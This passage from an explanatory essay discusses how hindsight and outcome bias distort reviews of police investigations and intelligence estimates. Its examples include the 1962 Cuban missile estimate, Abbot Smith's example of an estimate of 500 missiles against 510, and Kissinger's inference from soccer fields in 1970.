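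Whether a reviewer finds bias may also depend on the outcome of the case. Suppose detectives suspect a victim's husband early and spend most of their time investigating him. This looks like tunnel vision if he turns out to be innocent, but like persistence if he is guilty. Researchers could guard against this by giving reviewers the case file only up to the arrest, without revealing who was guilty, and by including successful cases among the failures.

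### When a good estimate turns out wrong

Reviewers of intelligence assessments have the same difficulty. An analyst who gives an event a 10 per cent chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens. If an office correctly gives each of 20 independent events a 10 per cent chance, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will occur. An inquiry will probably examine only that one, and it will find reports that look like missed warnings.

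This defence only partly excuses the estimators who assessed Cuba. Lehman's evidence about Indonesia and the pace of deliveries was available before 19 September, so they could have noticed that the old pattern was breaking down. But Washington had no sighting of the missiles by then, and careful analysts might still have called them unlikely. It is fair to criticise the estimators instead for being too confident and doing too little to find out whether they were wrong.

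Reviewers sometimes find it hard to say whether an estimate was wrong. Abbot Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, imagines analysts who predict that the Soviet Union will have 500 missiles of a certain type when it turns out to have 510. Most people would overlook the difference, but there is no rule for how large an error must be before the estimate counts as a failure. Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by choosing questions with a clear answer, such as whether a country attacked its neighbour, but they then learn less about the vaguer questions that take up much of an analyst's time.

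People are also more likely to remember inferences that proved right. Moore tells how, in 1970, aerial photographs showed new soccer fields in Cuba. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, took them as a sign of Soviet troops because "Cubans play baseball". The Soviet Union was indeed building a submarine base there. Kissinger's inference was a clever abduction, and the evidence was diagnostic if Soviet troops were much more likely than Cubans to want a soccer field. But if the fields had belonged to a Cuban school, probably nobody would have told the story.
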